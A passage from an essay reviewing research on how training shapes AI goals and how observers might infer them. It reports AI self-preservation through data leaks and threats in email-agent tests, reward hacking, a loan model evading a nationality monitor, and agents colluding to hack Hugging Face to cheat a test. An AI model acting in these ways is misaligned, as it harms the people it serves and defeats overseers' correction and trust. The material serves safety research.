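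The two models generalized differently. The model given the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, none of which had appeared in the fine-tuning. The model given the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Since the fine-tuning was identical, it cannot explain the difference between the models. But the documents might have produced the values without the cheese conversations. To check this, Li and colleagues trained further models on the documents and on general examples of how to be an assistant, leaving out the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less in the new domains than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds, so the result is unlikely to be due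 to chance in one run.

The documents openly attributed the value to Llama, so neither model had to infer a hidden motive from its cheese preferences. The cheese conversations may be better understood as getting the model to act like the assistant in its documents and share that assistant's values. On that reading too, the documents determined which of the candidate values the model adopted.

### Reasons against self-protection

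Li and colleagues then tried the method on a problem closer to safety. They tested models as email agents at a fictional company, where the agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user and looked nothing like the office scenarios.

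The comparison method fine-tunes the model without the documents, using only example answers and written reasoning that leads to them. The table shows how often two Alibaba models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

These reductions are large, but the spec addressed self-protection directly, so they do not show that the method would help with a danger its writers had not foreseen. The advantage over the comparison method also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough examples, the comparison method did as well on Qwen3-32B, and both scores approached zero, where the test is too easy to show which method is better.

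The office experiment also started with models already trained as assistants, whereas the cheese experiment started with base models. A model that already has some idea of itself as an assistant could treat the documents as a description of what its developers hope to see, and pretend to fit it. A schemer would do this whenever passing the test served its goals.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reasons themselves helped, or just the additional detail. They compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values behind them, and the third instead added many more specific rules, at the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. With explanations, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 6% to 0%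 on Qwen3-32B. With the extra rules, it fell to 12% and 2%. Reasons do seem to contribute something, but much of the overall benefit may come from spelling out the intended behaviour more fully.

### When a few examples favour the other motive

In the cheese experiment, every fine-tuning example fitted both values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a few examples do not. Its models work as dispatchers in a fictional shipping trade and choose which of five ships to send on each run. Some models were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who follow a set of principles called the Charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

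The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 example choices. In one version, the ship that the Charter required was always also the most profitable. In the other, they replaced 164 examples (2%) with cases in which the two motives conflicted and the dispatcher acted on the one that the model's documents had *not* described. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they tested, on new cases where the motives conflicted.

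| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers who follow the Charter | Follows the Charter in 90% of cases | 13% |
| Dispatchers who maximise profit | Maximises profit in 92% of cases | 46% |

The first column of results agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about cheese. In the second, 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words), thousands of times more text. Those 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that could distinguish the motives, and all of them favoured the motive that was absent from the documents. The other 98% fitted both motives, as most of the CoinRun levels did. When Baines and colleagues used a more balanced mixture, with 10% of the examples favouring each motive and 80% fitting both, both motives weakened.

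After the conflicting examples, the models with Charter documents followed the Charter less when doing so meant giving up more. Models without those examples followed it at much the same rate however much they had to give up. In ordinary conversation, the models given the examples still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as much as before. They had therefore not simply swapped one goal for another. A model can evidently learn to describe one motive from documents and then learn to act on another from examples.

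The training method also affects which goal a model learns. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of Google's Gemma models. With fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the Charter documents raised the rate of following the Charter by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning on tasks that also fitted both motives, the documents made a difference of only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. A version that wrote out its reasoning before answering often used the Charter to narrow down the ships, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the profitable one.

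Documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the Charter's seven rules. The Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed a dispatcher following those two rules with more general descriptions.

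We can generalize only so far from the cheese experiment, because ordinary training data are unlikely to fit two motives perfectly. If people sometimes reward a flattering answer over an accurate one, for example, those few cases favour a wish to please over a wish to be truthful. Documents that describe a truthful assistant may not offset them.

### Traits for Gemini, compassion for animals

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports another negative result. The study used three versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One was midtrained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, another on the same number about systems that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models scored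 in the expected order, but on tests in which they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents included the reasons behind each choice, so stated reasons do not always have a lasting effect. But most of the documents were fictional or journalistic scenarios about various AI systems, and the model was not later fine-tuned on examples of itself behaving well for those reasons. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the documents described the assistant that the model was about to become, and the later examples showed that assistant behaving as described.

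A team at Google DeepMind followed Li and colleagues more closely in its work on Gemini 3 Flash. Starting from a short list of good traits, it generated forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini that has them, as well as conversations in which the assistant displays them while giving advice on difficult problems. The team deliberately made its four tests different from this training. In one, the model acts as therapist to a client whose delusions grow over several turns, and in another, an automated auditor spends five turns trying to provoke it into violating a particular trait. The conversations improved results on all four tests, in some cases only mildly. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations, although the team spent weeks getting no benefit from documents. Early versions of the model could list the traits before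 they reliably acted on them.

The team also produced a case of goal misgeneralization by accident. It wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so it wrote examples of the assistant doing this. Each example was sensible, but because all the questions were unclear, the examples fit "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" equally well. The model learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?".

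To find such patterns, the team built a tool that searches training data for habits that occur too often. One was opening an answer by validating the user's feelings, which the team suspected of encouraging delusions. After the team removed the examples with that habit, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions just as often. The examples had taught the model a habit of style, but apparently not the readiness to agree that might cause such a habit in a person.

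In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to instil compassion towards animals, a value whose source is easier to trace because developers seldom train for it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents and another on questions with compassionate answers. On their 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the document-trained model scored 77% and the other 40%. The documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, although the training had not mentioned compassion towards people. But the advantage disappeared after further fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also uneven, because the document-trained model was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other on about 0.19 million.

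These documents presented concern for animals as something competent institutions practise because it leads to better results, and never stated that animals matter morally. A model trained on them could learn to want animals to be well, or it could learn to show concern for animals because it expects better results, like the forager who shares to get a larger portion. Both models could write the same compassionate answers, so we cannot tell from a high test score which goal a model learned.

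### Learning a belief from its effects

In all of these midtraining studies, the documents describe the assistant's motive, or at least the reason for its choice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, instead left the source of the behaviour unstated. They relied on a theory from cognitive therapy that a person's core belief about herself, such as that she is worthless or incapable, shapes her passing thoughts, her ways of coping and her explanations of events.

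Wu and colleagues wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with a particular core belief. They used six beliefs, three negative and three positive, and trained a separate version of each of ten models on each belief. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The models then answered a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. The researchers looked only at the parts that went beyond immediate reactions, such as how the model explained an event or what it would do about it.

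Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as they would by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect.

The reactions could also have taught a model to be generally gloomy or cheerful. If they had taught only that, a model trained on one of the three negative beliefs would have chosen all three equally often, but the trained belief made up about half of its negative choices rather than a third. The beliefs were not perfectly separate, though. Models trained on reactions from feeling unlovable moved more towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable", and the clinicians who checked the questionnaire also often confused those two.

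The effect extended to tasks unrelated to feelings. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable. The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers presented the reactions. The same sentences moved Llama-3.1-8B by 22.0 points when it learned them as its own replies, by 16.5 as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and by 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet.

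A model that chooses among replies on a questionnaire learned more than the sentences themselves, though it may not have a belief in the way a patient does. Pretraining on human writing has presumably taught these models which thoughts, explanations and actions tend to go together in people, so training a model on one of them also teaches it the others. CoinRun agents had no such pretraining and had to form a goal from what they saw on the screen.

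### Insecure code for a class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The models then also behaved badly on topics unrelated to code. Some praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

They also trained models on two comparison sets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the users' messages were changed to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

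| What the user asked for | What the assistant wrote | Bad behaviour outside coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code, without warning | Widespread |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | Almost none in ordinary tests |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | Almost none |

The first two rows have the same outputs and differ only in the requests. We would expect a malicious assistant to give people code with hidden flaws they didn't ask for, but the same code is harmless when a teacher has asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second set avoided the problem because the assistant's action no longer implied bad intentions. As with the cheese, the model's learned tendencies depended on which reason for the behaviour its training data supported.

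Developers can use *inoculation prompting* to influence what a model learns from such data. It is meant for training data with a bad trait that they cannot filter out, or tasks on which models often cheat. During training, they add an instruction that asks for or permits the trait, and afterwards they leave it out. They hope the model learns to show the trait when asked, and has less reason to adopt it as part of its character. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this in its own reinforcement learning, on models that were learning to cheat on their tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced the models' broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90%.

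### Traits that return in the right setting

Dubiński and colleagues found that the unwanted trait can survive such treatment and appear only in particular contexts. They took models trained to write insecure code for legitimate purposes and put the usual test questions inside a message about preparing class materials. The rate of bad answers rose from almost zero to 7.1% in GPT-4.1, but reached only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

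Inoculation prompts had stronger side effects. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned a small set of answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed in with thousands of harmless examples. Without inoculation, models trained on these answers gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the same distinctive format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also did so after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

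The last result is hard to explain if the models had learned that they may play a character when permitted, because the instruction there forbids it. They seem to have tied the behaviour partly to the wording of the prompt. The developers saw the inoculation prompt as a reason the behaviour was acceptable, but the model could have learned to treat it either as a reason or just as a cue. Both would have fitted the training data, where the prompt was always present.

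Some kinds of training weaken this effect. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation while training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then repeated the inoculation prompt in the test. GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave bad answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, and 3.1% when the training answers included full written reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and reasons first, which may be part of why inoculation worked better there.

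Harmless data can hide a trait in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was told to format its answer as Python code. In another mixture, only recipes with fish contained poison. A model trained on it behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the outing was a fishing trip.

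A model may therefore have learned more than one goal. When the training data contain a feature that separates good behaviour from bad, such as a request, a format or a fish, the model can learn both kinds of behaviour and use the feature to choose between them. The five rows of the forager's table don't cover this possibility, because in each row she has the same motive everywhere.

### A reason has to reach the model

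In the cheese experiment, fine-tuning favoured the same preferences in both models because those preferences made the models' answers closely match the examples. If this is the selection explanation, the two models share it but learned different goals. This would refute the view that a selection explanation determines the goal, as long as a steady preference across many topics counts as a goal.

A defender of the view could answer that the documents were part of training too, and that a proper selection explanation should mention them. With the documents included, we could have predicted which model would prefer American things. But training on the documents favoured changes that made the next word easier to predict accurately, and it did so for both models. We can tell the models apart only by what the documents said, which is part of each model's fuller history and not part of the effect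 that training favoured.

Li and colleagues also made up the reasons in the documents. They trained both models to prefer cream cheese because they wanted to test a training method. That reason was not in the training data, and neither model came to value testing training methods. One came to favour affordable things and the other American things, because those were the reasons in the models' training data.

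Suppose two companies train the sharing program from the same starting values, with the same training objective and the same recordings in the same order. One wants players to feel that the character cares about them, and the other wants to keep them playing for longer. The two programs will be identical, because training is a calculation in which each adjustment depends only on the program, the recordings and the training objective. Learning that the first company had kinder motives would therefore give an observer no reason to expect its program to care more about the band.

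Developers' reasons can still affect a model indirectly, by changing its training data. The kinder company might add recordings in which a player shares although nobody is watching, which would help to separate concern from a desire for approval. Explanations can also become training data themselves. OpenAI points out that language models learn from a vast amount of internet text, including discussions of AI safety. If a company publishes its reasons for rewarding some behaviour, a later model may well be pretrained on them.

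The same distinction applies to the forager. "Sharing kept ancestral bands alive" is a biologist's explanation, and her band may never have heard it. Her mother may have told her to share because the hungry suffer, or because people remember who was stingy. She heard these reasons while learning to share, so they could have influenced what she now wants, even if neither explains why the disposition spread.

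## If origin does not settle the goal, what evidence could?

The forager may not know which row of the table describes her. To find out, an observer can watch what she does and put her in new situations. If the agent is a trained system, the observer can also look inside it and read its training records.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. "Reward" here means whatever the agent acts to get, which may differ from what its training paid out. Even a complete record of perfect behaviour fits many rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an agent's best course of action stays the same if we replace its reward *R* with

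*R* + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

Here *s* is the agent's situation before a move, *s*′ is its situation afterwards, and *γ* discounts later rewards as before. *Φ* can be any function that gives each situation a number.

Suppose the program in the simulated band can move between two places, the camp and the river, and *γ* is 0.9. At first, only staying in camp earns reward. Then we add the extra terms, setting *Φ* to 0 for the camp and 10 for the river.

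| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in camp | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Walk to the river | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay at the river | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Walk back to camp | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The program still does best to stay in camp, even though walking to the river looks better in the last column. Staying in camp is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Walking to the river and staying there is worth 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, or 0. Walking there, coming straight back and then staying in camp is worth 9 − 9 + 8.1, or 8.1. Whatever the program does, the terms that *Φ* adds cancel out over time, except for the value of the place where it started, which it can't change.

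We could say that these are just two ways of writing down one goal. As long as *γ* stays at 0.9, the program would act the same with either reward even if we changed the paths between the two places. (If *γ* fell to 0.5, the new reward would send it to the river for good, and the original would still keep it in camp.)

Other changes to the reward do change the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible given infinite data of each common kind. One such change keeps an action's average reward the same but spreads it differently over the action's possible results. Suppose half of all fishing trips succeed. A program that values each catch at 10 will act just like one that values every trip at 5, successful or not. If a drought cuts the success rate to one in ten,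 a trip is worth 1 to the first program and still 5 to the second. The paper notes that combining data from several tasks reduces this sort of ambiguity, as it would here.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the agent has always acted as well as possible, but real agents forget things, misjudge and give in to temptation. An observer therefore has to infer both what they want and how they turn it into action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the link between reward and behaviour a *planner*. A planner *p* takes a reward *R* and produces *π*, the agent's behaviour in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

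The forager's sharing, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

- She wants the hungry fed, and she chooses sensible ways to feed them.
- She wants the hungry to starve, and she always chooses the action that serves this aim worst.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward it receives.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she then does, for its own sake.

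Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three descriptions, which we would normally dismiss as absurdly complicated, are simpler than they seem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Every description has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the last two add almost nothing to that minimum. The starving version reverses both the desire and the planner in the sensible one, which takes only a couple of minus signs. The sensible description is probably longer than the minimum because it has to list her particular wants and weaknesses. The measure depends on the programming language, so the argument covers only "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

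Watching her in more situations may not help, since each description can fit those too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently make such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't get these assumptions from evolution by treating our biases as the best use a limited brain could make of its resources in ancestral surroundings. That would work only if human goals were roughly what evolution selected for, which they say is false.

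Hardly anyone will suspect the forager of wanting people to starve, but milder versions of the problem are common. A chatbot that gives a poor answer may lack the skill to give a better one, or it may have some reason to hold back.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an observer who knows much more, including the agent's goal. The agent always does what it believes will best serve that goal, and it is right about the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. But the observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen if conditions changed.

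Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how often each one works. Its developers now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows past success rates and two sets of beliefs that fit them equally well.

| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients with good blood pressure (40% of the total) | 50% | 100% |
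| Other past patients | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the second drug, if the AI has one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, if it has the other | 80% | 40% |

B looks better for people with good blood pressure, but patients who had it naturally may differ in other ways from those who get it from a drug. An AI with the beliefs in the last row would choose A, and we could not have predicted this from its past behaviour.

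Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour rules out a choice. In this example, let *q* be the share of past patients who had good blood pressure. In the worst case for B, everyone else on the second drug would recover with A and nobody else would recover with B. B would then work for a share *q* of patients, and A for 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*). If *q* is more than two thirds, B still works for more patients, so we can be sure that the AI won't choose A. Past behaviour is a good guide when the new condition was already common in the old environment. Observing the agent in several environments also helps.

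Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out its choosing either treatment. Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder. Suppose the AI wants a stand-in for recovery that registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers. By the AI's own standard, B could then be up to 64 percentage points worse than A, compared with at most 40 in the original example. If we knew of no link between the stand-in and recovery, we could predict nothing.

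A selection history has the same limits, since it too records how agents behaved under past conditions. Even if we knew that the forager's ancestors all wanted hungry people to be fed, we could not predict what she would do at a fallen shelter without knowing what she believes about it.

### Varying the situation

An experimenter who can create the missing conditions doesn't have to rely on the past. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the agent's environments and the agent sees everything, acts perfectly and generalizes perfectly. Language models don't meet these requirements, but tests in well-chosen situations can still show that some goals are much less likely, as Batson's experiments on empathy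 did.

Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than an older one. It may care less about preserving itself, or it may be more reluctant to meddle with any process people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. An experimenter can compare how often the model interferes when doing so would save it and when it would not, since only a model that aims to preserve itself has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

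Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons in *Propensity Inference*, a study at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They built 11 simulated office tasks that gave a model a chance to do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They then varied 12 features of these tasks independently. Six features, which they called strategic, would matter to an agent pursuing an aim. These included a threat of replacement, a conflict between the model's goals and those of people, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about how to behave. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models.

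The strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the bad behaviour. Giving the model a goal and putting it in conflict with people had some of the largest effects. When either feature had a clear effect on a model in a given task, it increased bad behaviour in 92% of cases. This consistency across models and tasks suggests a general tendency.

The most interesting feature for the question of goals is whether the bad action would achieve anything. An agent that wants a result should lose interest in an action that can't bring it about. Changing this feature had little effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models were responding more to the story they were in than to the consequences of their actions. But the models may have missed the clues about consequences, which were often subtle, while a threat or a conflict often took up several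 paragraphs.

Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one task, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user to clarify, and the experiment counted the unsent email as bad behaviour. The models may have been resisting the user or may have thought that a tense situation called for a question.

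Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the tasks until models misbehaved in them, because early versions produced almost no misbehaviour. They tested each adjustment on random combinations of features to avoid building the expected result into the tasks. Some models also mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers say their work gives no direct evidence on the deeper questions about motive, because they had no explicit account of what the models believed or were trying to bring about.

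### Looking inside

An agent that makes a wrong move may have a different goal, or the right goal and a false belief. If we could read its beliefs, we could tell which. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square on grids drawn in text.

The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but equally well when they rotated or mirrored a grid, as we would expect of an agent trying to reach the square. Then they put a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key.

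Next they trained *probes*, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The best kind identified what was on a square about 70% of the time. The resulting map was blurry and often lacked walls, but it showed the model's position and the goal roughly where they belonged. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves according to this map. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the map. Some of those would match by chance, since an open grid often has two best moves out of four. But many of the model's errors look like sensible steps by an agent with a poor idea of where things are.

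A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model used the map their probe had read, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, so they couldn't show that the map was guiding the moves. They had also told the model where to go, so the experiment tests whether a model pursues a goal it was given. Finding a goal we don't already know is harder, because we don't know what to train a probe to look for.

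### Recovering an objective from training

Developers usually save copies of a model during training. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) use these copies to describe in ordinary words what a complicated reward has been encouraging. They give the same requests to successive copies and have another language model describe how the answers change, for instance "increase response length". They keep the description that best accounts for the reward, then repeat the process on the requests where the reward is still hardest to explain. Other models check that each description is clear enough to score answers by.

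To test a list of recovered objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a fresh model on that list alone. It earned more than 90% as much of the original reward as a model trained directly on that reward. They also examined a publicly available reward program meant to encourage helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, the objectives their method recovered included something undesirable, such as more willingness to discuss illegal acts. Asking a language model to list the objectives never revealed this. Human readers often could not identify an objective from sample answers chosen to illustrate it. They picked the right one from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

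The method needs the saved copies, the reward itself and a lot of computing, and it relies on the judgement of other language models. The recovered list is a better selection explanation because it details what training favoured, but it does not establish the model's goal. A model can earn nearly all of a reward while pursuing something else, as the CoinRun agents did by running to the right.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's own goal. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would rate highly, then asked four teams who did not know this objective to investigate. Marks and colleagues had given the model documents describing supposed quirks of those programs, much as Li and colleagues later used documents to give models reasons for liking cream cheese. They then trained it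 to exploit some of the quirks, and it went on to exploit others too.

The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. This is encouraging, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the teams were looking for one objective that somebody had deliberately put there. Ordinary training may produce several goals at once, or a tendency that no short description fits, and nobody would then have an answer to check the findings against.

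### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. An obvious motive was to cheat by taking the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported the incident as a theft of solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in August. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, judged that the agents' main goal was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

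Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes material that suggests a further motive. About 1,200 agents took part in the cheating, and some wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the group. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, stalled, and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. So an agent may have joined in to learn about the scorer or because the others were doing it, and different agents may have had different motives.

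METR's evidence came from what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning while they acted. Such writing is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it is still the agents' own account. There was far too much of it for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, who worked on the investigation, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to one week of a two-month episode.

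Researchers could check the conclusion with an experiment in a sealed copy of the test, giving some agents the answers and others a full description of the scorer. An agent that wanted the answers should stop looking once it has them, and one that wanted to understand the scorer should stop once it has the description. If agents stop after receiving either one, they probably wanted a high score and saw both as means to it. If an agent continues until the others stop, it may have been following the group.

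### Is there a fact to find?

All these methods assume that there is something to discover. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are less sure. They wanted clear examples of language models deceiving people on purpose, to test tools for detecting it, but found that most examples allow another reading. Labelling an example requires claims about what a model believes and wants, which they think are difficult at best, and at worst "possibly underdetermined" for current models.

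One example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. In another example, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. That could be a plan to get past the monitor or a habit of phrasing that training happened to strengthen. Role-play adds a further difficulty, because a model that lies when someone puts it in a story may intend to deceive or may only be playing a character who does.

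A sceptic can go further and say that in such cases neither description is the true one. A person who lies usually has other beliefs, plans and memories that fit one reading better than the other, but a language model may play different characters in different conversations, with nothing behind them that stays the same. Interpretationists would agree that neither description is the true one, as long as both fit everything the model would do.

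But what the model *would* do includes its behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Smith and colleagues themselves recommend changing a model's circumstances slightly to see whether its behaviour follows a plan or a cue. Someone can look sceptical when the dog whines and see whether it tries something else. With the loan model, researchers could announce that the monitor is gone. A model that was hiding its reasons might then start to mention nationality, while one with only a habit would probably go on as before. Many cases that seem indeterminate may therefore just not have been tested properly.

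Some ambiguity about a model's goal will probably remain. The models trained on data with poisoned fish recipes behaved well or badly depending on whether fish came up, and there may be no answer to which behavior shows what such a model *really* wants. We can still say what it tends to do in each setting. Similarly, we could find out whether OpenAI's agents would have stopped once they had the answers, even if we never decided whether they wanted anything in the way people do.

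### What the training history adds

Knowing how an agent was trained makes these tests much easier to design. A tester who has only the finished CoinRun agent could change the colours, the monsters, the speed of the game or many other things, but one who knows that the coin was always at the far right during training will move the coin first. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues suspect that their model went for the useless key because keys usually mean progress in games it has read about. If they are right, other objects that mean progress, such as coins or treasure chests, should distract it too.

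Training history can also help us tell whether a model is failing because it lacks the ability or because it is holding back. If a model solved thousands of similar problems in training and then fails an easy one, we have more reason to suspect that it is holding back than if it had never seen such problems.

Finally, a chatbot's training history changes the odds that it has a particular goal before any test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her chatbot wants to please people and a 90% chance that it wants to be accurate. She then learns that raters often preferred flattering answers to accurate ones in training. If she judges this discovery four times as likely if the chatbot wants to please as if it wants to be accurate, the odds that it wants to please rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. Next she gives it questions where the accurate answer will disappoint the user,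 and it flatters. If a chatbot that wants to please would do this eight times as often as one that wants to be accurate, the odds rise to 32:9, or about 78%. Without the history, the test would have raised them only to 8:9, or about 47%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the history can turn an ambiguous result into a fairly strong one.

Outsiders rarely have the records they would need to determine what goal a disposition serves. METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they can ask what motives drove an agent and how training and deployment produced them.
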